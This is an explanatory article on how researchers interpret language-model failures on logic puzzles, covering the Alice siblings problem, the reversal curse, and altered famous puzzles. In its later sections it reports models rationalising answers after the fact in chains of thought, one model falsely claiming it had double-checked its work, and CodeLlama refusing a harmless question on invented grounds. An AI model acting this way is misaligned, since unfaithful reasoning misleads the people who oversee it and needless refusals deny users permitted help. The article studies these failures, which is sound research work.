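# What failures on novel logic puzzles show about reasoning in language models

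## The competing explanations of a failed puzzle

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Researchers often use puzzles to test what these models can work out for themselves. *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) divides these puzzles into rule-based ones, such as Sudoku and mazes, where explicit rules define the legal moves and the goal, and rule-less ones, such as riddles, which depend on everyday knowledge.

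Language models' results on reasoning problems are hard to reconcile. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It took one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). A month later, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues reported in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got only 50.7% of a set of easy word problems right when they answered without extended reasoning, while people got 80.5% right.

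When a model fails a puzzle, other explanations usually fit as well as an inability to reason. The model may have recalled the solution to a similar puzzle, or it may have used a sound method and made a mistake at step 140. Sometimes the puzzle has no solution. The cause affects whether later models are likely to fail in the same way. Mistakes in carrying out a sound method tend to become rarer as models improve, but a model with no method for a problem may need a different kind of training.

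### From prediction to written reasoning

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce each token, it runs a forward pass, a fixed amount of computation that gives a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software then uses those probabilities to pick one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

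The fixed size of a forward pass limits a model's ability to solve puzzles. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that the transformer, the network design behind most current models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. A model can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text that later passes read, so the available computation grows with every token. The technique began as a prompting method in 2022, when researchers found that worked examples, or just the instruction to "think step by step", improved answers to simple logic and mathematics problems.

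Transformers can in principle do general computation if they can write out enough intermediate steps, according to a proof cited in the LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024). They can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time if the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof concerns what a transformer could compute with the right internal settings, and eggsyntax notes that training on text may never produce those settings.

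Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, routinely write out a chain of thought before answering. Their extra training typically starts with curated examples of written reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A longer chain can turn failure into success for the same model on the same question. An older model answering in one line and a reasoning model writing thousands of tokens do such different amounts of work that a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

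### One puzzle solved in several ways

In an old puzzle, the solver must measure out exactly 4 litres of water using a tap and two unmarked jugs, one holding 3 litres and the other 5.

The puzzle appears widely online, so a model can reproduce the solution from memory: fill the large jug, pour into the small one until it is full, empty the small one, pour the remaining 2 litres into it, refill the large jug, and top up the small one from it, which leaves 4 litres in the large jug. This is retrieval, which means producing an answer or a method by recalling something close to it from training.

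A solver that has never seen the puzzle can search instead, trying possibilities and rejecting those that fail. If it fills the large jug and pours from it into the small one, it reaches (3, 2), meaning 3 litres in the small jug and 2 in the large. If it then refills the large jug, it gets (3, 5). Both jugs are now full, so it can only empty one, which leaves it in a position it could have reached in one move from the start. So it goes back to (3, 2) and empties the small jug instead, which leads through (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 5) to (3, 4). Backtracking means returning to an earlier choice after it has led to a contradiction or to a dead end like this one. It requires the solver to keep track of where it has been.

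The puzzle can also be solved by a procedure that needs no guessing. The solver repeatedly fills the small jug and pours it into the large one, emptying the large jug whenever it is full and then pouring in whatever is left in the small one. After k fillings, the large jug holds the remainder of 3k divided by 5, which gives 3 litres, then 1, then 4. The same procedure measures 6 litres with jugs of 7 and 11 (the large jug holds 7, 3, 10, then 6). It reaches every whole number of litres up to the size of the larger jug, provided the two sizes have no common factor greater than 1. With jugs of 6 and 9, every reachable amount is a multiple of 3, so a solver that understands the procedure can tell that 4 litres is impossible. Algorithmic reasoning in this sense means applying a procedure that works for every instance of a problem, whatever its wording or size.

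Strategy choice, or deciding which method to use, comes before any of this. Suppose the puzzle includes a 4-litre jug and asks for the fewest steps. The right method is to fill that jug. A model that uses the famous sequence of pours instead can carry out each pour correctly and still get the question wrong.

Real solvers combine recall and reasoning. Most people who do long division, for example, remember the method and apply it to numbers they have never divided before, which takes more than recall.

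### What makes a puzzle new

A puzzle is novel if its solution did not appear in the model's training data, but it can differ from familiar puzzles in very different ways. A new version of a water-jug puzzle might replace the jugs of water with casks of wine, which changes only the wording. It might change the jug sizes to 7 and 11, or increase them until the solution takes hundreds of pours. It might also change the rules, so that every pour spills half a litre. A solver that knows the general procedure can still use it when the wording, numbers or size change, though it may need many more steps, but new rules may require a new method.

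Changing the numbers in a puzzle is a weaker guarantee of novelty than it seems. One concern is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that a model can also learn the form and structure of a family of questions. New numbers reduce this advantage but do not eliminate it. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions was 65% on the public set and 26% on newly generated ones. Nobody can say precisely what counts as new. Looking back at *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* after eighteen months, eggsyntax still knew of no good account of what falls inside or outside a model's training data.

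### Six explanations and what they predict

Wrong recall and wrong method are hard to distinguish in practice, and the riddle experiment shows why. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days. Models scored 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 human participants scored 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models treated the riddle as if it had a trick, which looks like a bad choice of method.

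But Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and to fail its twin. So at least part of the models' apparent preference for trick answers comes from recalling memorised ones. The effect also varied a great deal between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro switching to the literal reading on most of the twins. Since no model used its extended reasoning mode, the experiment doesn't show how many of these errors a chain of thought would prevent.

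*Missing search.* In the forum debate, the commenter ChosunOne held that models are "great at retrieval" but inherently bad at search in a new domain. The writer gwern suggested that training a model to follow instructions pushes it to put nearly all its probability on one next token, leaving little for the alternatives if that token is wrong. This was a conjecture from 2024, before reasoning models, and ChosunOne allowed that transformers might manage some search, but inefficiently.

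A model can score highly on a type of problem without having learned a general procedure for solving it. Fodor describes an experiment in which BERT, an early language model, was nearly perfect on logical deduction problems drawn in the same way as its training examples. When the problems were drawn from the same space by a slightly different sampling method, its accuracy fell, close to chance for the harder ones, because it had learned statistical quirks of the training sample. Daniel Tan, another commenter in the forum debate, defined reasoning about a problem as having learned the correct algorithm for it.

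A model may fail a puzzle because of an execution error, which is a mistake in carrying out a procedure that the model already has and was right to choose. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken suggested that such errors explain many failures on long tasks. With a 5% chance of error at each step, a model will complete 15 steps without an error only 46% of the time.

*A faulty test.* One of eggsyntax's three main pieces of evidence against general reasoning was a benchmark of scheduling problems. The top-ranked comment under eggsyntax's post pointed out flaws in the benchmark, which mean that a model may reason correctly and still be marked wrong. One sample solution relied on a ten-minute travel time between two San Francisco districts, which the question never mentioned. Another problem required a 14-day trip with stays of 5, 4 and 7 days, which add up to 16 unless each travelling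 day counts for both cities.

Experimenters can try to separate these causes by rewording the puzzle, enlarging it, supplying the algorithm, or having the model try again.

| Cause of the failure | Reworded | Enlarged | Algorithm supplied | Tried again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recall | Result changes sharply, for better or worse | Success only at sizes that training covered | Helps if the model lets go of the remembered answer | Usually the same wrong answer |
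| Missing search | Little change | Collapse as choices that need undoing multiply; long forced sequences stay easy | Helps if the algorithm removes the guessing | Lucky hits on small puzzles |
| Wrong method | Changes if the wording suggests another method | A shortcut that worked on small cases may give out | Large gain | Success when the model happens on the right method |
| No general procedure | Often a drop | Sharp drop beyond familiar sizes | Gain, if the model can follow the instructions | No success beyond familiar sizes |
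| Slip | Little change | Smooth decline | Little change | Errors in different places, frequent success |
| Faulty test | No change unless the rewording repairs the fault | Sudden failure where the fault begins, for instance at a limit on answer length | No change | No change, and other models fail the same items |

The explanations in the table overlap, so one manipulation is seldom enough to tell them apart. A model that does worse on a reworded puzzle may have relied on memory, or the new wording may be harder to read. Ryan Greenblatt raised the second possibility in the forum debate about a set of disguised puzzles that would have baffled most people too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts published failures into those fundamental to the models, those limited to an application, and those of robustness, where small variations in a question change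 the result. This classification is useful for seeing where failures occur, but the robustness class could include cases from nearly every row of the table.

If a model still fails a puzzle after being given a correct algorithm, a bad choice of method is very unlikely to be the reason. The more likely explanations are that the model made mistakes in executing the algorithm or that the test is flawed.

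### How far slips alone can go

Slips make the most exact prediction. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the errors are independent and the model never repairs one. Then the chance of a fully correct solution is

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and with eight discs the shortest solution takes 255 moves. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.99 completes it about 8% of the time, while one with probability 0.999 completes it about 77% of the time. Two models that look equally competent on any single move can therefore get very different results on the whole puzzle, with one usually failing and the other usually succeeding. The first model's chance of success falls to one half at about 69 moves, and the second's at about 693.

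The formula also shows when slips alone cannot explain a failure. Seven discs take 127 moves, about half as many as eight, so a model that solves the seven-disc puzzle 95% of the time should solve the eight-disc puzzle about 90% of the time. If it never does, either its rate of slips must have jumped or something else went wrong. Retries also help separate the explanations, because a model with an 8% chance per attempt will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 55% of the time, whereas a model with no procedure for the puzzle will keep failing. For this reason, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

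It is doubtful that real errors follow the formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of work, measured by the time a person would need, fitted data on models doing long computer tasks. He called the results only suggestive, and in 2026 he gave up the hypothesis because failure rates seemed to fall as a task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent fall. For example, suppose half the puzzles in a test have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.999. About 43% of all attempts survive the first 255 steps, and 71% of those survive the next 255. The model seems to grow more careful only because most attempts on the hard puzzles have already failed. A curve averaged over different puzzles is therefore poor evidence about what happens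 within any one of them.

### Failing to show an ability and lacking it

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A student who knows the material can fail an exam from nerves, for example, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers suspect that the success is shallow, but when it fails, they assume it lacks the competence.

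In one kind of letter puzzle, the solver is told that ABC changes to ABE and must work out how MNO should change. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires the solver to count positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accepted the drop in scores but disagreed about whether counting is part of the ability being tested.

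Competing processes inside a network can also hide an ability. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic have learned a correct general method but still given wrong answers because answers they had memorised earlier interfered.

Such defences can be abused, since an inventive defender can find an excuse for any failure. It is fair to ask anyone who claims a hidden ability to name the condition under which it appears. The best defences do this by showing that the same model solves the same problem once it has room to write. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the matter as inference to the best explanation, and so grants that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability that other evidence supports. A pattern of failures across related tasks is stronger evidence against the ability.

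Success on a puzzle is no easier to interpret than failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that passing one test does not establish a capacity. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro kept finding optimal plans at problem sizes where conventional planning programs failed. The model appeared to simulate an algorithm step by step, but that did not explain how it picked the right blocks out of a shuffled description without scanning the whole list. Finding out would require access to the model's internal activity.

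### The dispute over general reasoning

General reasoning, as eggsyntax defined it, is careful step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. In June 2024, the evidence that language models lacked this ability looked strong. Models did badly at rearranging blocks, at scheduling, and at the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, whose designer, François Chollet, regards a model as a store of ready-made programs. By November, much of this evidence no longer held. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reported that o1-preview solved 52.8% of disguised block puzzles, while earlier models had solved less than 5%. According to an overview of the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax now considers the question answered and sees no fundamental limit in the architecture.

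Fodor would not accept higher scores as an answer. He argues that a benchmark score means something only if it predicts performance on related tasks, and that developers weaken this link by treating benchmarks as targets. A test that checks only a final number does not show whether a model reasoned soundly or used a good heuristic. In February 2025 he extended the argument to reasoning models, which in his view imitate reasoning steps from their training data without learning the structure of a problem. That extension is now hard to defend, because contamination cannot explain the solution of an open problem, which had no answer to leak. His narrower point still holds, since even a correct proof does not show how the model found it.

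Research gathered by Quanta Magazine suggests that reading a model's chain of thought may not settle the dispute. A group at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models had minimal effect on the answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, takes such results as support for his view that models perform "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the model reasons "like a human would". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus greeted a prominent critical study from Apple with an article in Communications of the ACM titled *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, but Bubeck dismisses the study as the product of a training quirk in obsolete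 models.

None of them denies that the models get results. Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She worries about answers that are right for the wrong reasons, because nobody can rely on them where checking is hard. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google asks that a system apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning, which is a more testable standard.

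## Contradictory answers to short questions: Alice's siblings and reversed facts

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has 7, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and all the children have the same parents, each of her brothers has M + 1 sisters, whatever the value of N.

Researchers from the AI organisation LAION, the Jülich Supercomputing Center and other institutions gave this problem to several dozen language models. Their preprint, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reported a "dramatic breakdown" of basic reasoning in all the leading models. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account and also covers reasoning models.

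Only three of the 2024 models averaged above 40%: GPT-4o with 59%, Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Many others were close to zero, and Cohere's Command R+ never got the problem right. A model's accuracy could also change sharply with the numbers of brothers and sisters. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother.

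Somebody who understood the problem would not care which of these numbers appeared in it. The Decoder's *Even the most capable LLMs fail at simple logic task* noted that the researchers also varied whether the brothers or the sisters came first, but that order shouldn't matter either.

The size of the swings may be partly due to the very low temperature, 0.1, at which the researchers ran the models. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest next token. Suppose the answer comes down to one token, and a model gives the right number a probability of 55% and a wrong one 45%. At temperature 0.1, it will print the right number about 88% of the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, it will print the right number only 12% of the time. A slight shift in probability can therefore look like the difference between understanding a problem and not understanding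 it. Nezhurina and colleagues found the same main pattern at other settings, so the low temperature probably isn't the whole explanation.

### What went wrong in the Alice problem

When Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, GPT-4o and GPT-4 said her brother had either 4 or 5 sisters, and mostly 4. The wrong answer, 4, gives the brother the same number of sisters as Alice. Taking the most common of many answers is a standard remedy for random errors, but here it would have made the results worse because the models usually made the same mistake.

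The answer M is an understandable mistake, because it would be right if the question were about Alice's sister. Two sisters in the same family have the same number of sisters. Alice's brother has M + 1, because his sisters include Alice as well as her M sisters.

Nezhurina and colleagues used three easier questions to find out which part of the problem caused the trouble. Each kept the opening sentence about Alice's family and changed only what came after it:

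- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had done very badly on the original did well on these, and most of the swings disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative, because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. The models could read the numbers, work out that Alice was a girl and add her to her sisters, but they often failed to take the brother's point of view before counting. That looks like a wrong choice of method. It can't be a failure to recall a fact, since the question contains everything the solver needs.

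Models defended their wrong answers with confidence. When a prompt told Claude 3 Opus to think carefully and check its work, it noted that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but answered 4 without counting Alice. It added, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic." Llama 3 70B called the question a "classic lateral thinking puzzle" and concluded that Alice was her own sister. CodeLlama 70B declined to answer, citing respect for a person with Down syndrome, although the prompt mentioned no such person.

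Yet Claude 3 Opus also produced complete and correct explanations of the same problem. In the 2024 preprint, which The Decoder quotes, the researchers took this to mean that the ability to reason was "latently present" in the models but not under proper control. This claim is more careful than "breakdown", and the data support it better, because a model might guess the number 5 but is very unlikely to produce a valid argument for it by chance.

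### Reasoning models on new versions of the problem

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the Alice problem became public, and solved it almost every time. It did much worse on a version with two named children: Alice has 3 sisters and a brother called Bob, who has 6 brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? (The answer is 7, counting Bob.) Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination. To test whether contamination could produce this pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the problem with Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, but this experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause.

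The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on versions that were less likely to have leaked. In one, Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, and everyone in the group, including Alice, is friends with each other and with nobody else. The model must work out how many female friends a male friend of Alice has. The table compares the results with scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

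| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Across this problem and two harder ones, the larger reasoning models mostly averaged between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were above 70%. Training on written reasoning clearly helped, and about a thousand examples were enough for s1.1-32B. But in most of these models, accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed.

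The most striking swing in accuracy comes from a problem about two groups of colleagues, Alice's and Bob's. Within each group, everyone works with everyone else. Matilda belongs to both groups, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. The versions differ only in the number of Alice's female colleagues. o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one, but less than 10% of the time when she had six.

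This problem is probably harder when Alice has six female colleagues than when she has one, although Nezhurina et al. regard all versions of a problem as equally difficult. If she has one, that colleague must be Matilda, but if she has six, the solver has to notice that Matilda is among them and avoid counting her twice. The stronger o1-preview also did worse with six. This swing is therefore weaker evidence that models respond arbitrarily to numbers than the swings in the original problem, where changing the numbers makes no comparable difference to the reasoning required.

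All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The original question has been online for more than two years, so a perfect score on it today would be weak evidence of reasoning.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A different kind of contradiction appears when a model can recall a fact in only one direction. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

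To test this, the researchers needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they continued its training on a small set of new texts. For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order, and the test questions used wordings that were not in the fine-tuning texts.

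| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% partly reflects the marking, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. A model might score zero and still have partly learned the reverse direction, if it gave the right name a raised probability without choosing it. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of this. Given the description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models, more data and different training settings made no difference.

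The experiment with real celebrities is less controlled. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

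The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction. The researchers also point out that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. It probably arises because people write about Tom Cruise's parents far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children.

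*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact has to use the right inverse relation. "Mary is Tom's mother" becomes "Tom is Mary's son", but "Rex is a dog" doesn't justify answering "Rex" to the question "What is a dog?" The invented celebrities avoid this problem because each description was meant to fit one person.

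### Why this is a failure of recall

Models that show the reversal curse can still infer "B is A" from "A is B", an elementary step when both refer to the same person, if the fact is written in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with GPT-3. The model read, for example, that Daphne Barrington was the director of a certain film, and then had to say who the director was. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100%, apart from the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions. A model with 350 million parameters could therefore make the inference, while one with 175 billion failed on questions that required the same logical step but had to be answered from memory.

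The model can copy the right name from the prompt if the fact is there, but if the fact is stored in its weights, the internal values that training adjusts, it has to produce the name from the description alone. Training on "A is B" teaches the model to predict B after A but doesn't require it to predict A after B, so it may never form a link from B to A.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. After training on forward facts only, the weights needed to get from B back to A are exactly zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any other candidate. The GPT-3 experiment found the same result.

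Models can make errors even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave small GPT-2-type models sentences such as "The son of Michael is John" and measured whether they preferred the right name or a distractor. It treats errors on the reversed relation as a real weakness of such models. Berglund and colleagues had made the task easier by including three worked examples in each prompt. So models do not make the inference automatically, but larger ones seem well able to make it.

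One can still call the reversal curse a different kind of reasoning failure, since Berglund and colleagues describe it as the training process failing to draw a basic conclusion from what the model reads. People also find backward recall harder, for example when reciting the alphabet, but the researchers knew of no human effect as stark as this one. A model with this weakness will miss facts that its training data mention in only one order, though it may still reason perfectly well about facts that a user or search engine supplies.

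A chain of thought might help a model get around the problem. To name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list famous actors and use forward recall to name each one's mother until it found a match. The celebrity experiment left little room for such a search because its prompt asked for terse answers.

### Training the reverse direction

If the missing link comes from the way models learn, a change in training should repair it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps in a text as well as to continue it. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They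 also argued that more data alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many would appear in only one order even if a model were trained on the entire internet.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether small models repaired in this way have grasped that a fact and its reverse are the same fact. After ordinary training, the models still scored close to 0% on reversed facts, even though they had seen many other facts in both directions. The researchers then hid parts of each sentence and trained the models to fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, accuracy rose to 86.4% for BERT-Large, which reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% for Gemma-3 4B, which reads from left to right.

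They then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question would ask for, and accuracy fell to 0%. The models had succeeded earlier only because filling in the hidden name had given them practice at producing A from B.

The repaired models' internal activity also suggests that they store a fact and its reverse as two separate memories. If a model stored one fact and could recall it in either direction, its representations of the forward and reversed versions should be similar. Coda-Forno and colleagues found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple statistical classifier could not even distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one, although it could have missed a more complicated connection. The repaired models answer more questions, but apparently because they have memorised more, not because they have learned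 to deduce one direction from the other.

### Saying yes to both of two opposite questions

Models can also contradict themselves on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models questions such as whether film X came out later than film Y, and separately whether Y came out later than X. Exactly one of the two answers must be yes. They built 4,834 such pairs about films, books, places and other things, and had each model answer every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

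A pair of opposite questions counted as contradictory only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers across the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or towards no, and the error had to be in the same direction as that leaning. These conditions exclude most random errors. A model that chose yes or no at random would meet the accuracy condition in about 4% of pairs, but its answers would hardly ever lean consistently one way across the group.

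GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself most often, on 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. The best reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Sonnet's rate was low partly because it did not always reach a verdict; on 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses gave none. With a much larger thinking budget, it reached a verdict more often and contradicted itself slightly more often.

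In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it answered no, on the grounds that a place in the northern hemisphere cannot be south of one in the southern. The same reasoning implies that the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model again answered no, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

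Arcuschin and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model leans towards an answer and then writes an argument for it. In support, they found traces of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the written reasoning began. Another possible explanation is unstable recall, where a change in wording might lead the model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film. In the typical model, 18% of the contradictory pairs used the same facts but different arguments, which unstable recall cannot explain. In 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers suspect that the model selected these facts to fit the answer, but unstable recall could still explain many of these pairs.

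Faulty questions also inflated the models' rates, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers had finished removing ambiguous comparisons and from 0.04% to 13.5% afterwards. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so the very low rates of the best models may be entirely due to this ambiguity.

### Telling chance, recall and inference apart

A single contradiction is weak evidence of anything. Suppose a model gets each of two opposite questions right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It contradicts itself whenever exactly one of its answers is right, which happens with a probability of

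2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

So a model that is usually right about both questions will still contradict itself in nearly one conversation out of five. Repeating the questions can show that such a contradiction comes from random sampling, because if the model answers each question ten times, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues varied the temperature, and GPT-4o-mini's rate of contradictions stayed between 12.7% and 13.7%. If random sampling had been the main cause, lowering the temperature should have reduced that rate.

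Failed recall has a different remedy, which is to supply the facts. For the films, an experimenter would write both release dates into the prompt and ask again. If the contradictions disappeared, the model had been unable to retrieve the dates reliably. If they persisted over many attempts, the model had the facts and drew the wrong conclusion from them. A habit of saying yes can look like the same failure of inference, so it would also help to ask "Which film came out later?", which can't be answered with a yes.

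Consistency is an imperfect measure because a model that always makes the same mistake about the order of two films never contradicts itself, and neither does one that has memorised both answers. Tests that score consistency, including some on knights-and-knaves puzzles, therefore need to score accuracy as well.

### Easy questions in late 2026

Researchers now have to search for easy questions that leading models get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five recent models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain, easy for people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Each question they kept became part of a family of four close variants, and the test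 has 544 prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on all the variants in a family and over repeated attempts. Much of that drop would be expected from occasional errors. If errors are independent, four answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. The same five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could do everything the test asked, but not reliably.

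Less capable models can be far more erratic. One succeeded on nearly every family when it had four attempts, but was consistently right on only 18.6% of families. A user who tried such a model on two similar questions could easily conclude that it lacked an ability it would show on a later attempt.

Mistakes in visual perception, rather than logic, accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

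## Famous puzzles altered so that the known answer is wrong

A famous puzzle is a poor test of reasoning because a model may remember the answer. Changing the puzzle so that the remembered answer is wrong makes it a better test. A model that works out its answer from the question should still solve the new version, especially if it is easier, while a model that relies on memory will tend to give the old answer.

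Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers. They edited each one as little as possible, but enough to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

### Chameleons and football fans

In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

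The chameleons can never all become one colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Since −1 and +2 differ by 3, the remainders on division by 3 all shift by the same amount, so counts that start with different remainders will always have different remainders. Here the remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and would have the same remainder.

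The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.

A third version keeps this easy logic but changes the setting. There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third. Each Spurs fan meets an Arsenal fan, and everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

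Gemini 1.5 Pro got the trivial chameleon puzzle wrong. It worked through the remainders, as the original puzzle requires, and answered no. In doing so, it wrote that 47 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The correct remainder is 2, the same as for the 17 maroon chameleons at the start, so even this method allows an all-maroon island.

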